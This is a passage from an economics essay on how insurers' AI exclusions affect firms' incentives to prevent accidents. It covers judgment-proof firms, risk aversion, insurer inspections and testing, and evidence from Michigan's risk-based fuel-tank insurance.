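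The larger firm has no strong reason to buy insurance either, if it is risk-neutral. At a fair price it would pay $1 million a year in premiums to avoid $1 million in expected losses, and with any loading it would pay more than it saved. Parra and Winter describe corporations' purchase of insurance as a long-standing puzzle, since shareholders can protect themselves against one company's accidents by owning shares in many. They suggest that corporations are buying expertise. A fire insurer specializes in how to prevent fires, and it would be wasteful for each of its customers to do the same. If they are right, a firm that loses its insurer also loses access to that expertise, which s doesn't measure.

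The liability rule also matters. The example uses strict liability, under which the manufacturer always pays. Under negligence law, if courts accept supervision as reasonable care, hiring the engineers frees a firm from liability as well as making an explosion less likely. A firm then needs only $25 million in assets for hiring them to be worthwhile, compared with $33 million under strict liability. The smaller firm still wouldn't hire them, because it would save only $800,000. In a textbook negligence system, nobody would buy liability insurance, since taking care is cheaper than insuring against the results of carelessness. Shavell's explanation for why people do buy it is that courts make mistakes and employees slip up however well a firm manages them.

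### Firms can choose to be poor

So far the firms' assets have been fixed, but the larger firm could put its reactor into a subsidiary with $20 million and keep the other $180 million out of claimants' reach. If the firm were uninsured and fully liable, the reactor would cost it $2 million a year, half for engineers and half in expected damages. Through the subsidiary, it would hire no engineers and expect to lose $800,000 a year, saving $1.2 million.

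While the larger firm had full cover at a flat premium, it gained nothing by making itself judgment-proof, because the insurer would have paid for the explosion anyway. The exclusion gives it a reason to shield itself this way. If it did, it would supervise the system no better than before, even though losing cover ought to have made it more careful.

Parra and Winter mention an American court case about a taxi owner who divided the cabs among separate companies and deliberately left them short of capital. Courts sometimes make the owners of such companies pay, and lenders or business partners may refuse to deal with a subsidiary that has no assets to back it. Large companies also have reputations that they can't move into a subsidiary. How often firms would split themselves up this way after an exclusion is an empirical question, but the theory gives no reason to assume that a firm's assets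 will stay as they were at the time of the exclusion.

The size of the accident also matters. The smaller firm can pay in full for a $5 million leak, so it counts as solvent for leaks of that size, and losing insurance can only make it more careful about them (loadings aside). But it is judgment-proof for the explosion, so a single exclusion could lead it to spend more on preventing leaks and less on preventing explosions. Even a company with billions of dollars, such as a frontier AI developer, may be judgment-proof for a large enough disaster.

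### A solvent firm that misjudges its risk

The claim that a solvent firm never becomes less careful also assumed that the firm knows how much its precautions reduce risk. Suppose the larger firm's managers think that supervision would reduce the chance of an explosion by 0.75 percentage points, a quarter of the true figure. They value supervision at $750,000 a year and turn it down, although the firm would pay the whole $100 million if the reactor exploded.

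An insurer that knew the true figure could offer a $3 million discount. Even if the managers thought the insurer was wrong about the engineers, they might hire them to get the discount. Under an exclusion, the managers would go back to their own estimate and dismiss the engineers. With full cover, insurance gives this firm a stronger incentive than an exclusion does whenever s is above 0.25, the share of the benefit that its managers see for themselves.

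Trout expects mistakes like this to be most serious for rare disasters, which firms have few chances to learn from, and in young industries with many start-ups run by optimists. That seems plausible, but the argument also requires insurers to judge the risk better than the firms they insure. An insurer that has handled claims from hundreds of chemical plants may well know better than any one manufacturer how often such plants explode. Neither side has much data on a new AI system, and the manufacturer can at least watch it at work. If the insurer made the same mistake as the managers, it would offer the same $750,000, and its departure would not change the firm's safety effort.

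Managers who underestimate their risks are also reluctant to buy insurance. If the larger firm's managers think all their risks are a quarter of their true size, they estimate a 1 percent annual chance of an explosion without supervision. Going without insurance or engineers then seems to cost them $1 million, while buying both costs $2 million. Like the smaller firm, they would probably benefit from insurance only if somebody required them to buy it.

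Other factors can affect the condition in a similar way. A firm that expects the government to rescue it after a disaster stands to lose less than the value of its assets, a problem Trout calls charity hazard. Customers can have the opposite effect when they are the potential victims, because they may pay more for a safer product. Shavell notes that this gives firms a motive to reduce risk even if they couldn't pay all the damages. Neighbors of a chemical plant don't have this influence because they don't buy anything from it.

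### Risk aversion

The owners of a family firm with one factory can't absorb its loss as easily as shareholders with a hundred stocks can. They would pay more than their expected loss to avoid the risk, which economists call risk aversion. A common model, which Shavell uses in one of his illustrations, sets the owner's satisfaction equal to the square root of wealth, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

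With these preferences, the owner of the smaller firm would pay up to about $1.2 million a year for supervision when uninsured, which is twice what a risk-neutral owner would pay and enough to hire the engineers. The smaller firm then supervises the system whether it is uninsured or has risk-priced cover, so the exclusion does not reduce its safety effort. The owner of the larger firm would pay almost $3.5 million when uninsured, which is more than the cost of the harm that supervision prevents. Risk aversion therefore generally strengthens the case that exclusions make firms more careful, and in this example it sometimes makes them too careful.

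Shavell proves that, under strict liability and with fairly priced cover that depends on care, risk-averse owners buy full cover if their assets are above a critical level and none if they are below it. For the square-root owner in this example, that level is roughly $51 million. A firm with $60 million would therefore choose to insure even though it couldn't pay for an explosion itself, while the smaller firm still would not.

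When insurers can't observe care, risk-averse buyers partly solve the problem of moral hazard themselves by choosing partial cover. In Shavell's illustration, an owner with $150,000 faces a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000, which a $1,000 precaution would cut to 7 percent. Full cover costs $10,000 because the insurer expects its customers to take no precautions. The owner prefers $60,000 of cover for $4,200. With $40,000 still at stake, the $1,000 precaution reduces the owner's expected loss by $1,200, so the insurer can charge the lower rate without checking. Losing a policy like this removes less moral hazard than the flat-premium example suggests, because the customer was already being careful.

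Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 paper, which Healthcare Economist quotes, explains that insurance usually discourages efforts to prevent accidents if insurers can't see them, because it narrows the gap between what people have with an accident and without one. But more risk-averse people, who dislike that gap more, don't always do more to prevent accidents when they have no insurance. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that they always spend more on making a loss smaller, but not necessarily on making it less likely.

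Paying engineers to supervise the reactor makes the worst outcome slightly worse. If the reactor explodes anyway, the larger firm has $99 million left instead of $100 million, because it has paid their wages. An owner who thinks of little but the worst outcome could therefore reject supervision. The same owner would want a blast wall that halved the damage, because it would improve the worst outcome. Hofmann, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, finds that greater risk aversion increases spending on prevention only if the probability of loss is small enough. Chances of 4 percent and 1 percent are evidently small enough for the square-root owner, but the result would not carry over to an AI system that caused losses in most years.

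### When bankruptcy makes care cheaper

In one respect, having few assets makes a firm more willing to spend on safety. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that spending on precautions reduces the money a firm's victims can collect. If the smaller firm spends $1 million on engineers and the reactor explodes anyway, it would have lost that $1 million regardless, so the victims in effect pay for the engineers.

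With supervision, an explosion happens in one year out of 100, and in that year the smaller firm would have lost the money it spent on engineers anyway. The engineers therefore cost it an effective $990,000 a year instead of $1 million. They are worth only $600,000 to the firm, so it still doesn't hire them. Beard's effect would change this decision only if the chance of an explosion were very high. If supervision cut that chance from 43 percent to 40 percent, for example, the engineers' effective cost would fall to $600,000 and the firm would just break even by hiring them. Shavell says in a footnote that the effect could in theory make a poor firm too careful, but that it matters less the lower the probability of harm.

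According to research that Trout cites, the effect also applies only to spending that makes accidents less likely, not to spending that makes them smaller. It can still change which liability rule produces more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* revisits Shavell's model and finds that when precautions cost money instead of effort, strict liability produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. For rare disasters, though, Beard's subsidy is too small to restore the smaller firm's incentive.

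### Less care but also less use

The argument so far concerns how carefully the manufacturers run their reactors. Neighbors care about the total number of explosions, which also depends on how many reactors there are and how long they run. A defender of exclusions could accept that the smaller firm becomes less careful but argue that it will also use AI less, leaving the neighbors safer overall.

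This argument holds only if the smaller firm uses the system much less. Each hour of operation is four times as dangerous without engineers as with them, so if risk rises in proportion to use, the firm would have to cut its use by more than three quarters before the neighbors were any safer. It might do that if its bank refused to lend to it without insurance, because it would then have to stop using the system altogether. The argument is therefore strongest where someone strictly enforces an insurance requirement.

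Without such a requirement, a risk-neutral judgment-proof firm has a reason to use the system more. Suppose that running the reactor with AI earns $1.5 million a year before accident costs. If the smaller firm has to buy risk-priced cover, the engineers and the premium cost $2 million, so it leaves the system off. If it can go without cover, it expects to lose only $800,000 from accidents, so it runs the system without the engineers and creates $4 million a year in expected harm. Shavell argues more generally that judgment-proof firms take up risky activities too readily, and that having to pay a premium for the full expected harm corrects this.

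The defender's argument is stronger for the larger firm. Suppose the firm had silent cover and paid nothing for its AI risk. It would run the system without engineers, gaining $1.5 million a year, and its insurer would pay for any explosions. After an exclusion, running the system safely would cost the firm $2 million a year in wages and expected damages. That is more than the firm gains from the system, so it would switch it off. The exclusion would then prevent $4 million of expected harm from an activity whose risks outweighed its benefits.

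Some insurers may have charged by how much a firm used the technology, without offering a discount for employing engineers. Shavell thinks such pricing is usually feasible, since it is easier to count the gallons an oil company ships than to tell how careful it is. When an exclusion replaces such a premium, the smaller firm has less reason to limit its use of the technology. The larger firm has about as much reason as before, because it now bears its own expected losses.

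Reducing use also gives up the technology's benefits. If the AI system earned the smaller firm $5 million a year, society would gain $3 million from its use, after subtracting $1 million for engineers and $1 million in expected harm. If the bank demanded cover that no insurer sells, the explosions would stop, but society would lose that gain. Shavell suspects that banning liability insurance would usually reduce activity too much, and wonders whether too few teenagers would drive. He makes an exception for activities in which most participants have few assets compared with the harm they could do, and which most of them would do better to avoid.

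## What does an insurer tell a firm about safety besides the price?

So far the insurers of the two chemical manufacturers have influenced them only through the premium. Insurers also question, inspect and instruct their customers, and an exclusion can end that too. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers act like regulators, including pricing. The other six matter most to a firm that wants to be careful but doesn't know how. The furniture retailer's managers, for example, may never have considered that a chatbot could hurt somebody.

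### Before the policy starts

An insurer that covers AI would want to know whether the retailer's chatbot talks to customers or only to staff, whether it can issue refunds or only recommend them, and how much a person oversees it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, which sells AI cover, lists questions like these. The list also includes who in the company is responsible for AI risk and what powers that person has. A retailer that can't answer these questions learns what it doesn't know about its own AI risk before it pays any premium.

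Applicants often fill in such forms wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Checking every answer would be expensive, so insurers tend to accept most of them and look closely only at customers who later make a claim. The Cato Institute article defends this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, since they can lose their cover for a false answer. Under a blanket exclusion, the insurer pays no AI claims, so it has no reason to ask about the chatbot, and the retailer has no AI cover to lose if it lies.

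Insurers also have to ask the right questions. Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Her company supplies underwriters with evidence about AI, so she gains if they need new evidence, but the result is plausible. Verifying who is logged in, for example, doesn't check whether a chatbot correctly tells a customer whether a bookcase needs a wall bracket. An insurer that reused its cyber form would therefore teach the retailer very little about its chatbot.

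Conditions of cover go further, because the firm has to act on them. They can specify what counts as reasonable care, which negligence law leaves vague until a court decides. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers give full cover only to firms that manage AI risk properly, for instance by documenting their models and planning for incidents.

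A condition could be much more specific than that. Trout and colleagues mention the "rule of two", under which an AI agent should be able to do at most two of these things: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important internal changes. The retailer's chatbot reads strangers' messages and replies to them, so under this rule it shouldn't have access to other customers' accounts. The retailer wouldn't get that instruction from a blanket exclusion.

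### While the policy runs

Some insurers inspect the firms they cover or advise them on safety. Pollution insurers' engineers examine how landfill operators dispose of waste, and workers' compensation insurers show employers how to reorganize a workplace or train staff, according to the Cato article. Nuclear insurers have long varied their premiums by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' safety reports.

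Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test a customer's AI system, perhaps every three months. Testers would try to provoke dangerous behavior (red teaming) and measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. The customer would have time to fix any faults before a second round of tests, and could lose its policy if it didn't fix them. The company that supplies the underlying model could also tell the insurer which version the customer runs and whether its content filter is on. So far, only a few specialist insurers do any of this.

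An insurer that excluded explosions caused by the AI system would still send inspectors to the chemical plants, because it would still cover explosions with other causes. But an inspector who found nobody watching the system would have less reason to insist that engineers watch it, because the insurer wouldn't have to pay if the system caused an explosion.

A firm may fear cancellation more than a higher premium, because a firm that loses its policy may also lose its lenders and customers. Even a smaller chemical manufacturer that lost its policy might lose its bank loan the next month.

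CSIS gives an example of how much pressure losing insurance can create. In 2012 the United States and its European allies barred tankers carrying Iranian crude from getting liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. The sanctions weren't about safety, so a shipowner couldn't get the insurance back by sailing more carefully. To improve safety, an insurer has to say what a firm must do to keep its policy. A blanket exclusion sets no such condition, so the retailer keeps its policy whatever its chatbot tells customers.

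### After an accident

When the visitor sues over the bookcase, the retailer's insurer would normally investigate, pay for the defense and negotiate a settlement. A good investigation would also show why the chatbot wrongly answered that the bookcase needs no bracket. Trout and colleagues suggest putting the same question to the underlying model without the retailer's software. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the fault is probably in the model. If it answers correctly, the retailer should check its instructions and product data.

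Under CG 40 47, the insurer needs to investigate only far enough to show that the injury arose out of generative AI. After that, the retailer would probably have to hire its own lawyers and experts.

The exclusion might even discourage the retailer from keeping records. Trout and colleagues note that insurers can't enforce an exclusion for faults in an upstream model unless the insured firm has kept technical logs, and the same seems true of broader clauses. A retailer that saves every chatbot conversation can warn other customers after an accident, but it also keeps the evidence its insurer needs to refuse the claim. Nobody seems to have documented firms deleting logs for this reason.

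Insurers don't always share the lessons of an accident. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

### What many policies teach

A single retailer can hardly learn from its own accidents, because both careful and careless retailers usually go ten years without one. An insurer can compare many retailers. If it covers 1,000 that check their chatbots' answers and 1,000 that don't, it expects 10 claims a year from the first group and 20 from the second. The chance that the careful group has at least as many claims as the other is about 4 percent in any one year, but below 1 in 1,000 over three years. The insurer could then tell all its customers that the checks work, provided that the accidents are unrelated and that careful retailers don't differ in some other way. Small insurers don't insure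 2,000 retailers, so they pool their data through industry rating bureaus.

After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which analyzes pooled confidential claims files from insurers and recommends safer practices. Anesthesiologists who adopted these practices got premium cuts of 15 to 25 percent. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

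It is hard to say how much of that fall insurers caused. Trout and colleagues write that many people regard the project and similar work by mutual insurers as a major cause, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Anesthesiologists also got better monitoring equipment in those decades. According to the report, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent of claims, but that share could also have fallen because patients brought more minor claims. The insurers' clearest contributions were the discounts and the files, which researchers could hardly have assembled without insurers.

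Insurers can also fund research that no single customer would pay for. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was a new cause of fires. UL tested products, and insurers used its mark to decide which ones to accept before laws began to refer to its standards. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when faulty wiring sparks, and the US electrical code began to require them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 percent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Insurers deserve credit for creating the laboratory and giving manufacturers a reason to want its mark, but it's unclear how much they contributed to the later fall in fires, because they no longer fund UL and other changes in American homes also affected the count.

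The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers founded in 1959 and still fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Buyers read the ratings, so manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27 percent lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the institute's criteria. That is believable because the institute rates roof strength, although better designs also let regulators raise the legal minimum. Their report also links the institute to the 90 percent drop in deaths per mile over the 20th century, which is less convincing because the institute was founded more than halfway through the century.

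Insurers paid for this research because they were also paying for fires and crashes. An insurer that excludes AI from a retailer's policy saves nothing on that policy when chatbots become safer, so it has less reason to fund research on AI safety, although one such exclusion won't close a laboratory. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up a similar institute for AI. One neglected subject it could study is how large groups of AI agents fail when they interact. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people worldwide study this full-time.

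### The learning problem

If every insurer adopts the exclusion, the injured visitor's claim goes to the retailer, which settles privately, and no insurer records what happened or what it cost. Because insurers then receive no AI claims, they have little loss data for setting a price, so they renew the exclusion. Lawsuits and news reports supply some of the missing data, but many cases settle out of court. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include costs, which is why people have proposed better ones.

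An insurer that wanted to break this loop might lose money for a few years while it learned. It would also need reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to share the risk. Molk, in *Barriers to Insurance Innovation*, argues that because reinsurance contracts last only a year, reinsurers have little incentive to support cover that is small now but might grow.

Insurers can also estimate a risk from evidence other than past claims. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, but they had engineers who inspected reactors. The insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years.

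Old claims are even less useful for AI, because the retailer's chatbot may be running on a different model within months. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on tests. A test could measure how often the chatbot fails to mention the wall bracket, but not how many customers follow the advice, how many bookcases fall, or what a jury awards. Insurers need claims for that, although they might learn much of it from old claims about bad advice from human sales staff. Insurers are slowed down because they need claims to offer cover and must offer cover to get claims, but a determined insurer can probably get out of this loop.

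### Is there a way back?

Trout and colleagues take a gloomier view in one passage, where they call exclusions "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". AIUC has an interest in that claim. It sells the cover that excluded firms lack, publishes a safety standard for AI agents that underwriters could adopt, and employs three of the report's authors, including the lead author. (The other authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.)

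The claim is accurate for a single firm, since CG 40 47 doesn't list anything the retailer could do to have the exclusion removed. But it seems too strong for the whole market. CFC, Munich Re and Beazley already cover some AI losses, and the same report says that affirmative cover with limits in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. It also calls exclusions "a healthy market correction" and cites a Munich Re executive who expects firms to buy back the coverage they lose. The law firm Fenwick compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers first covered silently, then excluded, and now insure through separate policies. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature.

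The return of cover may also fail to reach the firms that most need an insurer's advice. Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy an extra specialist policy, and other firms may not realize they need one. Kenneally says many companies have lost AI protection they assumed they had, often without notice. Such a firm gets no advice from an insurer and doesn't know its own money is at stake, so it isn't any more careful. The argument that exclusions make solvent firms more careful therefore applies only to firms that know about the exclusions.

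### Was there any feedback to lose?

Insurers probably never used most of these channels for AI. Lockton Re found that general liability insurers don't underwrite or price AI risks, according to Carrier Management (2026). If so, they hadn't asked the retailer about its chatbot, set conditions for its use or sent anyone to test it, so an exclusion wouldn't end any of these practices.

Lockton Re (2026) wrote its study with Armilla, which sells AI insurance, and both could gain from demand for new policies. But Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, also says that insurers didn't design or price many existing liability policies for AI. Trout and colleagues themselves think that insurers are unlikely to build expertise while AI losses stay hidden in many kinds of policy. An insurer that paid for the bookcase accident might have recorded it as an injury from falling furniture. Insurers therefore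 already had trouble learning from AI losses under silent cover, and exclusions don't solve that problem.

Even underwriters who had thought about AI may have known little. Nearly half of those in the Lloyd's Market Association survey believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous AI agents. These results give little reason to trust the underwriters' impression, though they don't prove it wrong, because the two surveys covered different people and different questions.

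This reply is convincing about the present, except that silent cover did give insurers a reason to investigate and defend AI claims, which an exclusion removes immediately. It is less convincing about the future. Anesthesia insurers began to pool their files after malpractice had become expensive, and a run of bookcase claims might have had the same effect on retailers' insurers. By excluding AI before many claims have arrived, insurers avoid the losses that would have led them to study the risk. Firms therefore mainly lose feedback that might have developed over the next several years. The value of that feedback depends on how good insurers are at making their customers safer.

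### Do insurers make good regulators?

Legal scholars have argued about this for years. Ben-Shahar and Logue think that in some areas insurers could create better incentives than government does. They point out that an insurer that misjudges the danger of a chemical reactor has to pay for the explosion, while a government agency that makes the same mistake does not. Once a firm has paid its premium, the insurer also keeps whatever it saves by preventing accidents. Competition should help too, because an insurer that discovers a cheap safeguard can require it, cut its premiums by more than the safeguard costs, and win customers from its rivals.

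Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think that insurers usually achieve much less. According to Trout's summary of such skeptics' views, insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share and failed to coordinate with one another, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. Competition can work against safety because an insurer that demands round-the-clock engineers may lose the manufacturer to one that doesn't. The article on the OECD's site favors a bigger role for insurers, but it also describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, they guaranteed mortgage-based securities that they couldn't properly assess. Those guarantees made the securities more attractive to investors.

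Abraham and Schwarcz also object that much of what insurers do for safety only reduces the extra harm that insurance itself causes. The larger chemical manufacturer causes $1 million of expected harm a year when uninsured and $4 million with flat-rate cover. If its insurer sends inspectors who cut the $4 million to $2 million, the insurer can truthfully say that it halved the losses, but the neighbors still face twice the expected harm they would if the firm were uninsured.

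The objection is weaker for the smaller manufacturer. Its expected harm is $4 million a year with or without flat-rate cover, so the same inspectors would make the neighbors $2 million a year better off. Trout similarly sees little room for insurers to improve on the market when it comes to small risks or harm from a firm's own products, where customers already press firms to be careful. He sees more room to do so with catastrophes that don't involve a firm's products.

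On that view, the retailer's exclusion removes little useful regulation, while the smaller manufacturer's could remove a lot. But an insurer saves no more than its policy limit by preventing a catastrophe. With a $1 million limit, supervising the smaller manufacturer's reactor saves the insurer only $30,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for many visits by an engineer.

Trout complains that both sides have settled for collecting more examples. Better evidence has to come from particular markets, such as fuel tank insurance, where some insurers gave discounts for safer equipment, or cyber insurance, from which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a warning for AI.

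## Did risk-based premiums reduce leaks from fuel tanks?

In the late 1980s the United States had about 1.4 million underground petroleum tanks, roughly half of them at businesses that sold motor fuel. Many were bare steel, which corrodes, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought that as many as 200,000 were leaking. According to *Insuring Underground Petroleum Tanks* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, three new tanks could cost a station up to $82,000, and cleaning up contaminated groundwater generally cost $75,000 to $225,000. A bad leak could easily cost more than a small station was worth, so many owners were judgment-proof.

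Congress responded in 1986 with a financial responsibility requirement, under which owners who sold fuel had to show they could pay at least $1 million per leak. The EPA's detailed rules took effect from 1988. Owners could buy insurance or join a state fund, and large oil companies could rely on their own assets. Some states, including Michigan, offered cover at a flat fee. Michigan later required owners to buy insurance priced according to risk. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that Michigan's leaks then fell by over 20 percent more than those of its neighbors.

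### Insurers that turned down old tanks

Few insurers wanted this business at first. Two suppliers sold nearly all tank insurance in the three years before GAO's report, and one of them stopped in July 1987. Each either refused to insure tanks that were 15 to 20 years old or added a large surcharge. Owners also had trouble finding cover if they didn't regularly compare fuel deliveries with sales, which is a simple way to notice a leak. A new insurer in Minnesota turned down any tank over 20 years old and wanted the rest tested.

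Owners could overcome these refusals by replacing the tank or keeping better records, so they had an incentive to improve safety. But the incentive was crude, and apparently still is. In Risk & Insurance's *Environmental Liability*, Chris Smy of the broker Marsh says insurers resist covering tanks past a certain age even if they have passed their tests, so an owner gets no credit for maintaining an old tank well.

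At least six other insurers left the market or became inactive in it, which was closer to a blanket exclusion. Hartford Steam Boiler said it feared tremendous future losses. One tank owner asked 44 insurers for cover and got none. Another's premium rose from $10,000 in 1985 to $73,000 in 1987, although it had made no claims and added no tanks.

The market recovered within a decade. AIG, which had stopped insuring tanks in 1984 and told GAO it had no definite plans to return, was one of the three largest tank insurers by the mid-1990s, according to EPA's *State Funds In Transition* (1997). The average premium for a good tank fell from about $1,000 in 1989 to $400 in 1996. But the government had helped insurers with a financial responsibility requirement that created customers and new technical standards that made tanks safer. AIG's officials had said they saw no reason well-built and properly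 managed tanks couldn't be insured once those standards applied. AI insurers don't have an insurance requirement or technical standards on that scale to help them.

### Cover at a flat fee

Station owners protested that they couldn't find or afford insurance. By May 1990, 36 states had responded by creating funds to pay for cleanups, according to GAO (1990). Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989 that paid for site cleanup and harm to third parties.

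An owner typically paid a fund $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was rusty steel or new fiberglass. Most of the fund's money came from a fuel tax of about a cent a gallon. Because the fee was far below the expected cost of leaks, nearly all owners joined, careful or careless. Comparisons between states therefore aren't distorted by risky owners choosing one kind of coverage and safe owners choosing the other.

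The funds did require owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials seldom seem to have withheld money from those who didn't. William Foskett of the EPA told Yin and colleagues that paying for cleanups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". An owner therefore gained little from the fund by preventing a leak. (Trout notes that federal backstops for terrorism and nuclear accidents also charge essentially flat rates, a precedent that matters for proposals to create a state backstop for AI.)

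By the mid-1990s, the state funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money for claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund. Michigan's legislature had planned to move owners to private insurance gradually by 1998, but the state declared its fund insolvent in April 1995, and the fund accepted no new claims after June 29 (Michigan Legislature, *S.B. 738*, 1996). The federal requirement still applied, so nearly all owners suddenly had to buy private insurance. Indiana had set its fuel tax high enough to cover claims from the start and changed little.

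### What the insurers charged for

Private premiums depended heavily on the tank. Zurich, one of the main insurers, charged these base rates in 2004 for $1 million of cover with a $5,000 deductible:

| Age of tank | Single-walled, per year | Double-walled, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 11–15 years | $500–700 | $320–356 |
| 21–25 years | $1,100–1,380 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

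*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that Zurich took 10 percent off for each extra safeguard, such as an advanced leak detector. It also says that Zurich's rates in the mid-1990s were generally higher but had a similar structure. Quotes the EPA published in January 1997 fit this. Three insurers asked between $825 and $1,350 a year for a station with three new fiberglass tanks. For a station with three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, one asked $3,800, another $5,610, and the third declined.

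These differences were big enough to affect what owners bought. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one, but it saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year sooner, which was more than the roughly $2,700 cost of spending the money a year early, under the paper's assumptions about interest rates and construction costs.

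Experience rating, which raises the premium after a leak, mattered much less. Zurich added 10 percent after a leak, or 20 percent while the claim was still open. For the station with three 25-year-old tanks, that is at most $830 a year. Ten years at the higher rate would cost the owner about $8,300, a small fraction of the $125,000 average cleanup cost. Nearly all of the financial reward for safety came from features the insurer could check before a leak, such as a tank's age and number of walls. A chatbot has no equally simple feature that predicts whether it will give dangerous advice.

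### Fewer leaks in Michigan

Yin and colleagues used state records of about 236,000 tanks. Stations stay in these records after they close. The researchers counted how many facilities (mostly gas stations) reported a leak each year from 1990 to 2003, and left 1995 out of the comparison because Michigan switched to risk-based premiums partway through that year.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
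|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until December 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. To separate the effect of insurance from this trend, the authors subtracted Illinois's fall from Michigan's. The difference is 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities a year, or 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. With about 26,000 facilities in the state, this is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year and 3,200 fewer over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs. That sum excludes any harm to health and what owners spent on replacing tanks sooner.

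The calculation assumes that without the switch, leaks per 100 facilities would have fallen by the same number in Michigan as in Illinois. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it might be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. Michigan's rate would then have dropped to about 3.5 without the switch, compared with the actual 2.56, and the switch would have prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200. The main conclusion still holds, because Michigan's actual rate is more than 20 percent below the expected rate, whether the comparison is with Illinois or Indiana.

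### Better tanks or fewer stations?

Leaks could have fallen because owners took more care of their tanks or because they closed facilities. Nearly two thirds of the facilities open in Michigan in 1990 had shut by 2003. But the share of facilities in use fell by almost the same amount in Illinois (57 percentage points) as in Michigan (56), so a higher closure rate doesn't explain Michigan's result.

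Michigan stations that eventually closed had reported 18 leaks a year per 100 active facilities, compared with 10 in Illinois, and the leaky ones closed faster after 1995. Risk-based premiums should have this effect because they make a station with bad tanks expensive to keep open. In Illinois, many owners of substandard tanks seem to have waited for the federal deadline, and the number of active stations dropped abruptly in 1999.

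Stations that stayed open throughout also improved more in Michigan than in Illinois. Their leaks fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 a year in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. By the study's estimate, these stations account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois, and stations that closed account for the rest. Closures account for a larger share of the extra improvement over Indiana, but the Indiana data are worse.

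In Shavell's terms, part of the gain therefore came from more care and part from less activity, and the drop in activity was concentrated where activity was most dangerous. The evidence for more care is indirect, because nobody had collected data on which stations relined their tanks or tested them more often. Stations that stayed open in Michigan cut their average number of tanks from 3.6 to 3.1, while those in Illinois stayed at 2.9. The number of tanks over 20 years old stayed at 1.0 per station in Michigan and rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in Illinois. Because tanks age, Michigan's owners must have removed some to keep that number constant, but they still had more old tanks per station than owners in Illinois.

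### Did owners hide their leaks?

The records contain only leaks that somebody reported or discovered. If tank owners in Michigan became more secretive after 1995, the number of recorded leaks would fall even if just as much fuel was escaping.

Yin and colleagues doubt that insured owners hid leaks. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and an insurer could rescind the policy of an owner who lied about past leaks. Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30 to 40 percent of facilities a year. Buyers of a station normally test the soil, and states require an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removes a tank. An insured owner would also save little by hiding a leak, because the insurer would pay for most of the cleanup.

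But that last argument applies only to leaks the insurance covered. According to the EPA, private insurers generally wouldn't cover an already contaminated site unless someone else was responsible for the known cleanup costs. A Michigan owner who found an old leak in 1997 might have to pay for it, while an Illinois owner could still have the state pay. Who pays can greatly affect reporting. When Florida offered in the 1980s to pay for every old leak that owners reported, it expected fewer than 1,000 reports and got 9,470.

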